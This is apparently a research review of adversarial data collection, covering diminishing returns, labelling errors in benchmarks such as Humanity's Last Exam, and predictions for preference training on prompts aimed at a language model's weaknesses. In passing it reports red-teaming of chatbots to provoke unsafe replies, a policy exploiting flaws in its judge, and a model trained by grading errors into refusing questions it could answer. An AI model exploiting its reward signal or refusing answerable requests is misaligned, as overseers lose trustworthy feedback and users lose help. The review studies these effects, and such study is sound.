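The dynamic data overtook the standard data only after round four, by which point, according to the theory, progress may already have stalled. The two findings are compatible because the theory describes what can go wrong, and the 20-round experiment may not have been a worst case. The theoretical limit also leaves room for a large improvement after round three.

I think a more important reason is that the two kinds of round differ so much in size. In the theory, developers get all of a model's mistakes after each round. In the experiment, a round of dynamic collection produced about 350 usable hypotheses, or 35 per paragraph. Many of these had not fooled the model, and those that had were a small sample of everything it would get wrong. It may therefore take many real rounds to equal one idealized round, and 20 real rounds may not even have reached the theory's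 third round. This is an inference, since nobody has measured how the two compare.

The theory's error floor can't explain why accuracy levelled off in the experiment. The formula $\epsilon^2/8$ gives at most 12.5%, even for a learner that gets everything wrong, and the best RoBERTa model still had an error of 15.6%. Forgetting may have contributed in some other way, because the experiment tested the newest model instead of a vote among models, and the theory guarantees less for any single model. But the amount of data or the network's ability could equally have been the limit. Collecting the same total number of examples in five large rounds and in 20 small ones would separate the value of more rounds from that of more data.

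### Later evidence on diminishing returns

When Shirali and colleagues published in 2022, they knew of no experiment with more than 20 rounds. No experiment with human writers and a control group seems to have exceeded that number since. The later evidence comes from shorter projects and from loops in which programs generate the attacks.

Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (*Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, 2024) ran four rounds of German hate speech collection on Dynabench, changing the method each time. Annotators first invented their own examples, then checked translations of Vidgen and colleagues' English examples that had fooled the German model. In the third round they checked newspaper sentences that the model had wrongly flagged, and in the fourth they edited difficult examples to reverse the label. Training on all four rounds raised the model's macro-F1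 from 62.3 to 82.2 on the project's own test set. Earlier rounds helped more than later ones, and performance on ordinary web data fell slightly after the second round.

The project also compared 800 training examples from each round with 800 drawn from all four. These are the changes in accuracy on the German version of HateCheck, which started at 76.8%:

| Added training data | Change in points |
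|---|---|
| Round 1: invented examples | +2.8 |
| Round 2: mostly translations | +1.2 |
| Round 3: newspaper sentences | −2.1 |
| Round 4: mostly edited examples | +1.3 |
| 800 from all rounds | +9.8 |
| All 7,701 | +12.2 |

The mixed sample gave 80% of the improvement with about a tenth of the data. Balance is probably part of the reason, since most of the translations were hateful and almost none of the newspaper sentences were. But the invented examples were fairly balanced too, and 800 of them helped far less than the mixture. At least in this project, using several ways of finding failures seems to have mattered more than collecting a lot of data with any one. The project had no standard group, so we can't tell how ordinary examples would have compared.

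Repeated training on errors can also make a model forget. In *LLMs-as-Instructors* (2024), a version of the language model Mistral-7B went through three cycles of training aimed at its errors. With each cycle it learned fewer new items and forgot fewer old ones, but learning fell faster than forgetting, and by the third cycle the two numbers were almost equal. *SyncLoop* (2025) reports that a maths model got worse at problems from the first cycle after training on those from the second.

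Forgetting was much more severe in *Continual Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (CARL) of False Data Injection detection* (2024), where a detector of falsified data faced a new automated attacker in each cycle. As the detector learned to handle the next attacker, its accuracy against the original one fell from 71.6% to 23.6%. After about four cycles, it had almost completely forgotten the original attack. Starting each new detector from the previous one didn't prevent this. The human projects kept examples from earlier rounds in the training data, which should protect against forgetting on this scale, though the theory shows that it doesn't guarantee complete protection. More generally, *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) finds that neural networks commonly forget, although it proves that an ideal learner, which updates its beliefs by the rules of probability, does not.

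A model can plateau before it reaches its limit. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), a model learned over six rounds from playing a game with people who were not trying to make it fail. It stopped improving in rounds four and five, then improved again. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), a sentiment classifier was still becoming more resistant to one type of automated attack after 100 cycles, although its accuracy under attack had reached only about 48%.

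Updating the attacks still seems to help with newer models. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a model that blocks forbidden actions. Over ten matched rounds, updating the attacks reduced successful attacks by 24% compared with training on a fixed set of attack strategies, though the model also wrongly blocked slightly more actions.

A loop can eventually run out of failures to train on. In *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026), the number of successful attacks available for training a language model fell from 5,784 to 11 as the cycles continued. The model may still have weaknesses that the current methods don't find, but further training then requires new kinds of attack or a much longer search.

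## How many apparent model failures are labelling errors?

When a model disagrees with a label, either may be wrong. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but the wrong labels remain, so labelling errors make up a larger share of its apparent failures. The figures from Adversarial NLI and *Beat the AI* fit this pattern. Labelling errors are now a practical problem for Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 test built from questions that leading models had failed. Experts dispute about 15% of its answers.

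### The arithmetic

Take a task with two labels. Suppose that a share $\delta$ of the labels is wrong, that the model is wrong on a share $e$ of the items, and that the two kinds of mistake are independent. The model and the label disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, because two wrong answers out of two possible ones must match. The share of disagreements that are label errors is therefore

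$$\frac{\delta(1-e)}{\delta(1-e) + (1-\delta)e}$$

The table shows what happens to 10,000 items when 2% of the labels are wrong.

| Model's real error rate | Real failures found | Label errors found | Label errors as a share of disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,960 | 160 | 7.5% |
| 2% | 196 | 196 | 50% |
| 0.5% | 49 | 199 | 80% |

From the first model to the last, the number of label errors hardly changes, but the real failures almost disappear. Once a model makes fewer mistakes than the people who wrote the labels, most disagreements between the model and the labels are label errors. To find 100 real failures, someone would have to check 108 disagreements with the first model and about 500 with the last.

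The mistakes are probably not independent, since a confusing item can mislead both the model and the writer. When both choose the same wrong answer, the item isn't counted as a failure. This overlap makes label errors a smaller share of the disagreements if the model is less accurate than the labels, and a larger share if it is more accurate. If half of the last model's mistakes coincided with wrong labels, the 80% would rise to 87.5%.

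When people try to fool the model, $e$ is the model's error rate on the examples they write. Skilled writers raise $e$, which lowers the share of apparent failures that are labelling errors. But if their tricks also confuse other people or the writers themselves, the labelling error rate $\delta$ rises too.

### Checking in Adversarial NLI

Nie and colleagues published error rates from before and after other people checked the labels. The last two rows of the table follow from the first two.

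| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent errors, as a share of submissions | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Confirmed errors, as a share of submissions | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Unconfirmed errors, as a share of submissions | 11.4% | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| Share of apparent errors that checkers confirmed | 62% | 49% | 49% |

Between the first two rounds, confirmed errors fell by more than half, but unconfirmed ones fell by only a quarter. By round 2, an apparent failure was about as likely to be unconfirmed as confirmed. Some of the unconfirmed cases are ambiguous rather than mislabelled, and in others the checkers were probably wrong.

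Checking removed most of the bad examples. An expert reviewed 500 development examples from each round, all of which had passed the check, and found that only 3% to 4% had an ambiguous sentence pair or a debatable label.

Nie and colleagues also compared training on confirmed model errors with training on the same number of unverified examples. The confirmed errors were much more useful, and in the later rounds models trained on the unverified examples performed at chance. A more likely explanation than wrong labels is that the model had little to learn from examples it already got right. Most of ANLI's unverified examples are failed attacks, where the model's answer matched the writer's label, and that match is a rough check on the label. If 10% of labels are wrong and the model errs independently on 20% of items, only 2.7% of the items where the two match have a wrong label. Confirmed errors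 also resemble ANLI's own test examples, so training on them would help on any test drawn from that dataset.

### Hard questions and bad questions

In *Beat the AI*, three non-experts tried to answer each development and test question. Bartolo and colleagues considered a question answerable if at least one of the three gave an answer matching the writer's, and discarded it otherwise.

| Model in the loop | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa |
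|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions | 88.0% | 85.4% | 82.6% |
| Human F1 on the test set | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |
| Attempts that beat the model | 59.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% |
| Attempts that beat the model but were unanswerable | 7.2% | 6.9% | 7.6% |

The last row is the share of unanswerable questions multiplied by the success rate, assuming the checked questions were typical. It stays at about 7% whichever model the writers faced. The writers apparently produced unanswerable questions at a steady rate, and these became a larger share of the dataset because answerable questions that beat the model became rarer.

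But it doesn't explain the fall in human scores, since the test sets no longer contained the questions nobody could answer. The remaining questions must have been harder or more open to different answers.

It is difficult to tell a hard question from a bad one, because in both cases a checker may give a different answer from the writer. Suppose a question depends on noticing that "the elder brother" refers to someone mentioned two sentences earlier. A hurried checker may get it wrong even though the label is right. If "the elder brother" could refer to either of two people, a checker may give an equally good answer that doesn't match the label. Both kinds of question work well against a strong model, so a writer paid to fool it has reason to write either. Bartolo and colleagues say that quality and difficulty become harder to separate as the model improves, and that their check inevitably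 discards some valid questions.

More skilled checkers with more time can help distinguish hard questions from wrong labels. Agreement with the label should rise if the question is merely hard, but not if the label is wrong. Showing checkers the writer's reasoning is cheaper, but a persuasive explanation can also convince them of a wrong answer.

Only the development and test questions went through this check. If the training questions were similar, about 12% of those written against BiDAF and 17% of those written against RoBERTa were unanswerable. That may partly explain why training on the questions written against RoBERTa hurt performance on ordinary questions more.

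### Labels that are coin flips

Shirali and colleagues also prove a theorem about their idealized loop, in which annotators report all of the newest classifier's mistakes, when some labels are unreliable. They assume that a share $\delta$ of the items has random labels and the rest have correct ones. The classifier's training error can now be up to $\epsilon$ above the lowest possible.

The theorem holds when the share of random labels is larger than the learner's error ($\delta > \epsilon$) and the number of rounds is at most of the order of $\delta/\epsilon$. Under these conditions, randomly labelled items make up at least a constant share of the training data, however small $\delta$ is.

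Suppose, for example, that 10% of the items are labelled by coin flip and $\epsilon$ is 1%. The first classifier can't predict the random labels, so it disagrees with half of them, which is 5% of all items. It can be wrong on at most another 1%, so at least five sixths of the reported failures are randomly labelled items. The next training set is half original data and half reported failures, so the share of randomly labelled items rises from 10% to at least 47% in one round.

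A better learner increases the share of random items among the first reported failures. With $\epsilon$ at 0.1%, that share would be at least 98%. The limit on the number of rounds is needed because a classifier's permitted error on the original data grows with each round, so real mistakes may eventually dilute the random ones. Shirali and colleagues warn that classifiers trained on such data may do unexpectedly badly on correctly labelled items.

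Real projects are better protected than this, because they mix a small sample of failures with a lot of older data and check the labels. But checking works less well on ambiguous items than on clear mistakes. If each checker is equally likely to choose either of two labels, a majority of three will agree with the writer half the time.

### A hundred questions in thirty hours

*Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan, 2022) describes writing adversarial questions from the annotator's side. All three annotators had postgraduate degrees in linguistics or language technology. They wrote 100 questions on Dynabench for a contest, against the best question-answering model of the time, which did not change while they worked.

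Dynabench recorded 47 cases in which the annotators fooled the model. By the annotators' own count, before anyone else had checked, two of these were their own mistakes in marking the answer. They also found ten real failures that Dynabench had scored as correct answers, so it missed 18% of the failures they found. The main cause was the word-overlap score that Dynabench uses to judge answers. When the right answer was "A sequel to Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy", it accepted the film's title alone. It also accepted opening hours that ended at 3:30 pm instead of 6:00 pm.

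Scoring errors can hide real failures as well as create false ones. Some cases are debatable. One question asked for the "full location" of a television show's plot. The model answered "South Pacific Ocean", but the annotators wanted "A mysterious island somewhere in the South Pacific Ocean". They had noticed that the model tended to give short answers and were exploiting this.

The 45 successes took almost 30 hours of work, or about 40 minutes each. In Adversarial NLI, a confirmed error had taken between three and six minutes on average, though that was an easier task for the writers. Many of the successful questions were so contorted that nobody would ask them in real life. One begins "Despite knowledge of which fact does Buffy still allow herself to pass". Romero Diaz and colleagues suggest scoring questions for naturalness, which would also give writers a reason to avoid convoluted sentences.

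### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI made Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. They used model failure to choose questions, as Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe in *Humanity's Last Exam*. Contributors tested each question on several leading models before any person reviewed it. The models had to get exact-answer questions wrong and do no better than chance on multiple-choice questions. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this screening. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the prizes were \$5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and \$500 for each of the next 500.

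A question with a wrong official answer almost always passes this filter, because the models are unlikely to give the same wrong answer. If 3% of the submissions had wrong answers and all of them passed, they would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 questions that reached human review, or 16%. The filter can therefore multiply the share of wrong answers by about five, and a filter made of stronger models would multiply it by more.

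The review that followed was fairly light for questions of this difficulty. Reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, but they did not have to fully verify an answer if doing so would take more than five minutes. The organizers later offered rewards for reported errors and had students audit the questions. Even so, Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers.

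The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that an outside audit by FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, judged about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers wrong or misleading. The audit combined human review with AI analysis. Phan and colleagues' own figure for a similar set of questions is 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count an answer as disputed. The rule for settling disagreements may therefore explain much of the gap between 18% and 29%.

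In the most thorough audit, *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba sorted all 2,500 questions into 668 that were sound, 1,143 that they corrected and 689 that they could not settle. Many corrections changed only the explanation, which plays no part in the scoring, so the almost three quarters of questions that were corrected or unsettled can't all be counted as wrong. Seven models gained 30 to 40 points on the text-only questions where the team had changed the question or the answer, and 8 to 12 points on the full text-only set. For most of the models, the ratio of these gains implies that about 26% of the text-only questions had such a change, which is a better estimate of how many were wrong.

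One example is a question about a technique in which a small language model guesses the next words and a larger one accepts or rejects the guesses. It asks how often guesses are accepted if the two models are identical. The official answer was less than 100%, because hardware rounds numbers slightly differently in the two steps. The corrected answer is exactly 100%, which is right in theory, so a model that gave the textbook answer had been wrongly marked as failing. But labelling errors can be hard to distinguish from model failures, and here the original answer describes what may really happen on a computer.

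The correction method itself may have produced some of the 30-to-40-point gain. Zhai and colleagues had models attempt every question eight times and used the results to help find suspicious answers. Models could also propose corrections. Experts made the final decisions, but if the models' answers influenced them, models would score higher on the corrected version whether or not the corrections were right. The corrections didn't reverse the order of any two of the seven models, but they narrowed some gaps. GPT-5.2, for instance, went from 7 points behind Gemini 3 Pro to 5 points behind.

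The models were also confident in many of these supposed mistakes. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the mismatch between stated confidence and accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections. Questions where a model confidently disagrees with the label are therefore a good place to start looking for labelling errors. In 2011, *Beat the Machine* paid people more for finding mistakes that the model was confident in, but with a strong model the same bonus could reward people for examples that are mislabelled.

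As models improve, disputed answers can account for a larger share of their remaining failures. In early 2025, the models tested scored below 10%, so even if they got every disputed question wrong, those questions made up only about a sixth of their failures. The best score on Scale Labs' leaderboard is now 54.8%, which raises the maximum share to about a third. For a model that scored 75%, the maximum would be over 60%.

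The organizers have responded with new versions. Scale Labs describes HLE-Rolling, updated in September 2026, as a replacement for the original once models reach its "noise ceiling". It includes corrections from outside experts, but the organizers also replaced some easy questions with harder ones. If "easy" means that models answer them correctly, this again removes questions whose listed answers are probably right, so the new ones need especially careful checking. A refined version called HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. It already makes up 10% of the overall model score in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. No outside audit of its answers seems to have appeared yet.

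### What the checks throw away

Stricter checking removes more bad labels, but it also removes more good examples, especially hard ones. The table shows how often an example is kept under each of two rules for a two-label task, assuming that three checkers work independently.

| Example | Two of three agree with the writer | All three agree |
|---|---|---|
| Right label, checkers wrong 10% of the time | 97% | 73% |
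| Right label, checkers wrong 30% of the time | 78% | 34% |
| No right label, checkers guess | 50% | 13% |
| Wrong label, checkers wrong 10% of the time | 3% | 0.1% |
| Wrong label, checkers wrong 30% of the time | 22% | 3% |

A majority vote works well when checkers find the task easy. On hard examples, it discards a fifth of the good ones and keeps a fifth of the bad ones. Requiring unanimous agreement removes nearly all the bad labels but also discards two thirds of the hard examples the project set out to collect. Real checkers also share misunderstandings, so more wrong labels get through than the table shows.

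Expert review lowers the checkers' error rate, which improves both outcomes. It is the best option for difficult material if the experts have time to work out the answer. Five minutes is often too little for a research-level question, and a hurried reviewer may accept a plausible but wrong answer or reject a correct one that goes against the usual view. Experts also disagree, as the range from 18% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam shows.

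Discarding every disputed example gives the cleanest labels but also distorts the dataset most. The 20-round experiment on ten paragraphs discarded between 30% and 37% of its hypotheses this way. Some were surely mistakes, but others may have been the subtle cases that are most useful for training. In a test set, the same policy can make models look better than they are, because it leaves only questions that people easily agree on.

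Dropping uncertain questions can also tilt an exam towards fields where answers are easy to verify. Among the questions that failed Zhai and colleagues' first check, the auditors could usually decide whether an answer was right in mathematics and biology, but most of the answers in physics, engineering and the humanities remained uncertain. Zhai and colleagues kept the uncertain questions as a separate group, noting the source of the doubt and the kind of expert who might resolve it, so that researchers can report scores with and without them. Developers could similarly give disputed training examples less weight, although none of these projects tested whether that works better than discarding them.

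## What do these findings predict for prompts aimed at a language model's weaknesses?

Preference prompts that target a model's weaknesses usually have no single right answer for other people to confirm, so the older findings may not apply to them. The findings still suggest seven testable predictions. The best supported is that a judge's mistakes will build up among the selected prompts. The least certain is that targeted prompts will beat ordinary ones only after many rounds.

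### What changes without a right answer

Nie and colleagues expected their method to work for other classification tasks and for ranking, but wrote that "it is less clear how the method can be applied in generative cases." For those cases, Kiela and colleagues proposed either asking annotators whether a model's text is good enough or turning generation into multiple choice, with convincing wrong answers among the options. Preference training is closer to the first approach, but its labels record which of two responses is better, not whether either is good.

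In Adversarial NLI, a confirmed error showed that the model had failed and also supplied the right label. In preference training, a prompt can expose a real weakness without producing a correct response. Often both responses come from the policy, so both may be wrong. For example, if a user asks how to contest a parking fine and the policy invents a regulation in each response, the label can only mark which invention is better.

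The human rater, reward model or language model that decides what counts as a failure can also be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that reasonable raters can disagree, and that a rater may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compared the labels in open preference datasets with the scores of a separate reward model, and found a noticeable share of disagreements in most task categories. Sometimes a model writes the prompts too. In *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (2024), a "creator" model develops new prompts from the existing ones that seem most informative for the current policy.

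### How clear is a preference label?

The formula behind reward models, known as the Bradley-Terry model, also shows how clear a preference label should be. If responses $A$ and $B$ have true qualities $r_A$ and $r_B$, then $A$ gets the label with probability

$$\sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

With a gap of 2, a single rater gives the better response the label 88% of the time. With a gap of 0.2, that falls to 55%. A majority vote of three independent raters would raise these figures to 96% and 57%. Reaching 88% with a gap of 0.2 would take a majority vote of about 140 raters.

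These percentages hold only if all raters are equally sensitive to quality. *MixDPO* (2026) points out that existing methods usually assume equal sensitivity across prompts and annotators. If a hurried rater is half as sensitive, the 88% falls to 73%.

Only the gap in quality between two responses matters, so two poor responses can still give a clear label if one is much worse. But when a policy fails on a prompt in the same way every time, the gaps are probably small. Prompts on which the responses vary in quality should give clearer labels. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) measures this spread as reward variance, the variance of a reward model's scores for the policy's responses to one prompt. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) builds on a theoretical result that higher reward variance makes training faster, and *MMR1* (2025) proves that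 the expected improvement from a prompt is at least proportional to its reward variance.

Suppose a response either passes or fails, and the policy passes with probability $p$. The variance of the outcome is $p(1-p)$, which is zero if the policy always fails. Two responses differ in quality half the time when $p$ is 50%, but less than 10% of the time when $p$ is 5%. Sampling more responses helps. When $p$ is 5%, the chance of at least one pass is 23% with five responses and 64% with twenty.

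*Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* tested whether hard prompts are less useful for training. For each of about 61,000 prompts, a reward model scored ten of the policy's responses, and the researchers called the quarter with the lowest average scores hard. They then trained on either the hard prompts or an equal number of the others. Tulu, an 8-billion-parameter model, started with a length-corrected win rate of 18.1% on a standard comparison. Training on the hard prompts raised it to 24.2%, and training on the easier ones raised it to 29.5%. For the hard prompts, choosing the best of 20 responses or taking the preferred response from a 70-billion-parameter model did not improve the final results, so weak labels are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

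Low scores are also an uncertain sign of weakness. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that adding the same number to every response's score on one prompt leaves the Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged. Training on preference labels therefore doesn't determine how scores on different prompts compare, and a low average may reflect the prompt's subject instead of bad responses. In the experiment with Tulu, though, the scores seemed to track difficulty, since they and GPT-4o's own ratings put sampled prompts in the same quarter more than 85% of the time.

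Researchers disagree about whether to prefer small or large gaps. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) measures the gap according to the model in training and selects pairs with small gaps as the most informative. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) instead measures the gap using ratings from another language model. It found that pairs with small gaps led to slower training and worse results with the usual method, though it argues that better training can make them useful. The ideal pair may have a clear winner that the model in training does not yet recognize.

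### 1. Gains will be largest on prompts made the same way

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* found that training on adversarial questions mostly helped models answer other adversarial questions. Training on prompts aimed at a language model's weaknesses should similarly help most with new prompts from the same writers or program, and least with prompts from ordinary users.

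The analogy is good for weaknesses in particular tasks or subjects, but weaker for habits that affect every response. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". When the grader rewarded long answers, the models also gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. If a policy's weakness is a habit like rambling, correcting it on a few prompts could improve responses to all prompts.

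Testing this prediction would require a second policy, trained on as many ordinary prompts as the first policy had targeted ones. The prediction would be wrong if the first policy's advantage over the second were as large on ordinary prompts as on new targeted ones.

### 2. Ordinary performance will suffer unless ordinary prompts are mixed in

When Bartolo and colleagues mixed ordinary questions into the training data, RoBERTa no longer did worse on SQuAD. In the randomized question-answering study, though, mixing mainly protected performance on the kind of ordinary data in the mixture. We should therefore expect ordinary prompts to protect performance mainly on the types of request they contain. A developer who mixes in everyday conversation, for example, could still find that the model gets worse at programming.

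The losses may be smaller for a language model. Without mixing, RoBERTa had to learn question answering entirely from the adversarial questions, whereas a policy can already do most ordinary tasks when preference training begins. The prediction is wrong if a policy trained only on targeted prompts does as well as before on a broad set of ordinary tasks, or if it does worse but mixing in ordinary prompts doesn't reduce the decline.

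### 3. Keeping only successful attacks will be worse than keeping all attempts

In the randomized study, models trained on questions that had fooled the target model usually did worse than models trained on a random sample of all attempts. But Nie and colleagues found that confirmed errors were more useful than unverified examples.

For preference prompts, the prediction depends largely on how success is defined. If every sampled response has to be poor, successful prompts will tend to have small quality gaps between responses and unclear labels. If one poor response is enough, many successful prompts will have responses of mixed quality, which should make good training data. Failed attacks can also give unclear labels, because both responses may be good. The prediction is therefore much firmer under the strict definition.

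Researchers could test this prediction by taking prompts from a single group of writers and training one model on the successful prompts and another on an equal number of randomly chosen attempts, with the same checks on the labels. If the model trained on successes did at least as well as the other on both ordinary and new adversarial prompts, that would count against the prediction.

### 4. Prompts will stay partly useful for later policies

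RoBERTa learned almost as much from questions written to fool the much weaker BiDAF as from questions written to fool RoBERTa itself. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, adversarial data also helped a newer model that no worker had tried to fool.

A preference prompt may stay useful for longer than its label. A classification example has the same correct answer whichever model trains on it, but an old preference label compares two responses that a newer model might never produce. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes this mismatch as a general problem with fixed preference datasets and suggests collecting new preferences during training. A developer can keep the old prompts and pay only for new responses and labels.

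Some direct evidence suggests that difficulty carries over from one model to another. In the experiment with Tulu, the difficulty rankings of two models had a correlation of about 0.68. More than 9,000 prompts were in the hardest quarter for both, which is about 60% of that quarter, compared with the 25% expected by chance. But this is weak evidence about a much stronger successor, which may answer nearly all the old prompts well. The prediction fails if old targeted prompts help the next policy no more than ordinary prompts do when both sets have new responses and labels.

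### 5. Prompt types will narrow toward what works

People who wrote questions to fool BERT asked fewer about dates, and analysts who wrote hate speech reused templates that worked. But the 20-round experiment found slightly more variety in dynamic data than in standard data. Retraining can remove the reward for repeating a trick, so prompts will probably lose the most variety when the policy changes slowly.

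The range of prompts could narrow much faster when a program writes them. Suppose two types of prompt start out equally common, one succeeds 40% of the time and the other 10%, and the program writes each new batch in proportion to the last batch's successes. If the policy doesn't change, the first type makes up 80% of the second batch, 94% of the third and over 98% of the fourth. A developer can prevent this by reserving part of each batch for each type, which is easier to enforce with a program than with hundreds of paid workers.

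The prediction applies to collections without such a rule. It would be wrong if, over several rounds, the selected prompts stayed as varied as those from a control group with no model to attack. The comparison should count kinds of failure as well as topics, since a thousand prompts on different subjects can all use the same trick.

### 6. Judge errors will accumulate among the selected prompts

As a classifier improves, wrong labels account for a larger share of its apparent failures. Shirali and colleagues proved that items with random labels can come to make up a large part of the training data. Preference training has a further problem when one judge both selects the prompts and labels the responses. If that judge scores good responses as poor, it adds the prompt to the training set and then probably mislabels the responses too.

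Training can also make a judge's errors matter more. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward model can be accurate on average and still mislead the policy, because training pushes the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates.

Yue and Vance's main experiment shows that a few grading errors can teach a model to refuse questions it can answer. Their 750 training questions included twelve about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that a version of Llama answered correctly. A strict grader rejected eleven of those answers. After training, Llama said "I don't know" when asked for 98% of the 187 former-state capitals that it had previously got right and that were not in the training questions. It could still answer 94% correctly when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know". In a separate test with a less strict grader, changing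 only the twelve verdicts by hand, from all accepted to all rejected, raised these refusals from 5% to 90%.

Mistakes about individual answers spread much less. When a judge rewarded particular wrong answers, only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. Consistent errors about a kind of prompt may therefore do more harm than the random errors in Shirali and colleagues' theory. This experiment didn't select prompts for weakness, but doing so would probably have made things worse, because the judge's scores would have made former states look like a weak spot and the next round would have included more questions about them.

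Using several judges may not help much. A majority vote of five judges, set to be equally strict, caused Yue and Vance's two models to refuse 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they knew. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) gives a likely reason: judges trained on related data can share the errors that training finds.

Experts could check this prediction by labelling random samples of selected and unselected prompts in every round, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The prediction is wrong if the judge's error rate is no higher on selected prompts than on unselected ones, or if its error rate on selected prompts doesn't rise as the policy improves.

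### 7. Any advantage will appear late

In the 20-round experiment, dynamic data showed an advantage only after the fourth round. In Shirali and colleagues' theory, progress can stall early, so an advantage may never appear.

This analogy is the weakest of the seven. Adversarial data overtook standard data partly because the standard data had stopped helping. A policy that already handles ordinary prompts well may have reached that point before the first round, in which case targeted prompts could help more than ordinary ones from the start. But unclear labels and judge errors could delay or cancel the benefit.

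The words "if at all" would make the prediction almost impossible to refute, so a test should focus on the timing. The prediction would be wrong if targeted prompts beat an equal number of ordinary ones in the first round or two, on a test that nobody designed around the policy's weaknesses. If targeted prompts cost twice as much to find and label, as dynamic examples did in the 20-round experiment, a fair comparison would give the other policy twice as many ordinary prompts.

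### Why language models might behave differently

The strongest objection to these predictions is that the classifiers were small and could learn little from difficult examples. A more capable model may learn from prompts that a weaker one cannot use. When *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* repeated its comparison using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the disadvantage of hard prompts shrank from 5.3 points to less than half a point. Llama has the same number of parameters as Tulu, so the difference is more likely due to its earlier training than to its size. If the trend continues, current models may lose little from training on difficult prompts, which would weaken predictions 2, 3 and 7. A more capable model would not solve the problem of judge errors, because it has fewer real failures to outnumber them.

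Preference prompts can also be far more varied than the classifier data. The 20-round experiment used ten paragraphs and one task, while people can ask a language model for almost anything. Training on varied prompts might teach a model more general lessons and make a single trick less likely to dominate. Variety also makes labelling harder, since few raters can judge a legal argument, a proof and a poem equally well.

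Another difference is that developers can sample new responses in every round. If a model learns to exploit a flaw in its judge, its new responses will contain the exploit, and a more reliable rater can correct it. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) shows that this works when the judge overrates responses that the original model rarely gives, because training makes them common enough to show up in new samples. It fails when the judge underrates typical responses, since the model learns to avoid them and the new samples no longer reveal the mistake. The refused capitals look like the second case. Once the model only says "I don't know", nobody sees the correct answers that the judge would have rejected. The paper's remedy is to label samples from a distribution that covers both the original model's responses and those of the model trained on the judge's scores.

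Finally, the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model may offer some protection. With it, the policy typically learns to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the distribution of training prompts, $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far their responses to a prompt differ, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This should limit forgetting and make it harder to exploit the judge.

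The protection is incomplete, however. Yue and Vance used such a penalty, and their model still stopped answering almost a whole category of questions. The formula also averages the penalty over the training prompts. If these all target weaknesses, it does not directly measure how much the policy's responses to ordinary prompts have changed. Adding ordinary prompts to $D$ would extend the penalty to them, so the penalty works best together with the mixing recommended in prediction 2.

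## Have the predictions held when adversarial rounds were run on generative models?

The predictions have held only partly. In safety experiments, as predicted, training on attacks has mainly made models resist similar attacks, attackers have repeated what worked, and automatic judges have often been wrong about which attacks succeeded. For general helpfulness, however, a system that writes prompts targeting areas where its policy performs unevenly did well from the first round, with no ordinary prompts in the training mixture, which contradicts two of the predictions. The safety evidence comes from more studies, but most of them never trained a comparison model on an equal number of ordinary prompts.

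### Crowdworkers against chatbots

The main experiments with human writers date from 2021 and 2022. Dinan and colleagues had earlier asked workers to get offensive messages past a classifier. *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021) studied chatbots, which can write offensive messages themselves. Crowdworkers held 14-turn conversations with a range of chatbots and tried to provoke unsafe replies, and three other people checked the labels. The researchers used these 5,784 conversations to train and test a classifier that monitors a chatbot. When the classifier detects an unsafe message from either side, the chatbot changes the subject.

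The table compares two classifiers of the same size by their F1 scores for unsafe messages. Both were trained on the Wikipedia comments and on Dinan and colleagues' messages, and one was also trained on the new conversations.

| Test set | Without the new conversations | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on chatbots | 60.7 | 80.8 |
| Dinan and colleagues' adversarial messages | 85.9 | 83.9 |
| Dinan and colleagues' standard messages | 95.1 | 93.6 |
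| Wikipedia comments | 84.8 | 83.3 |

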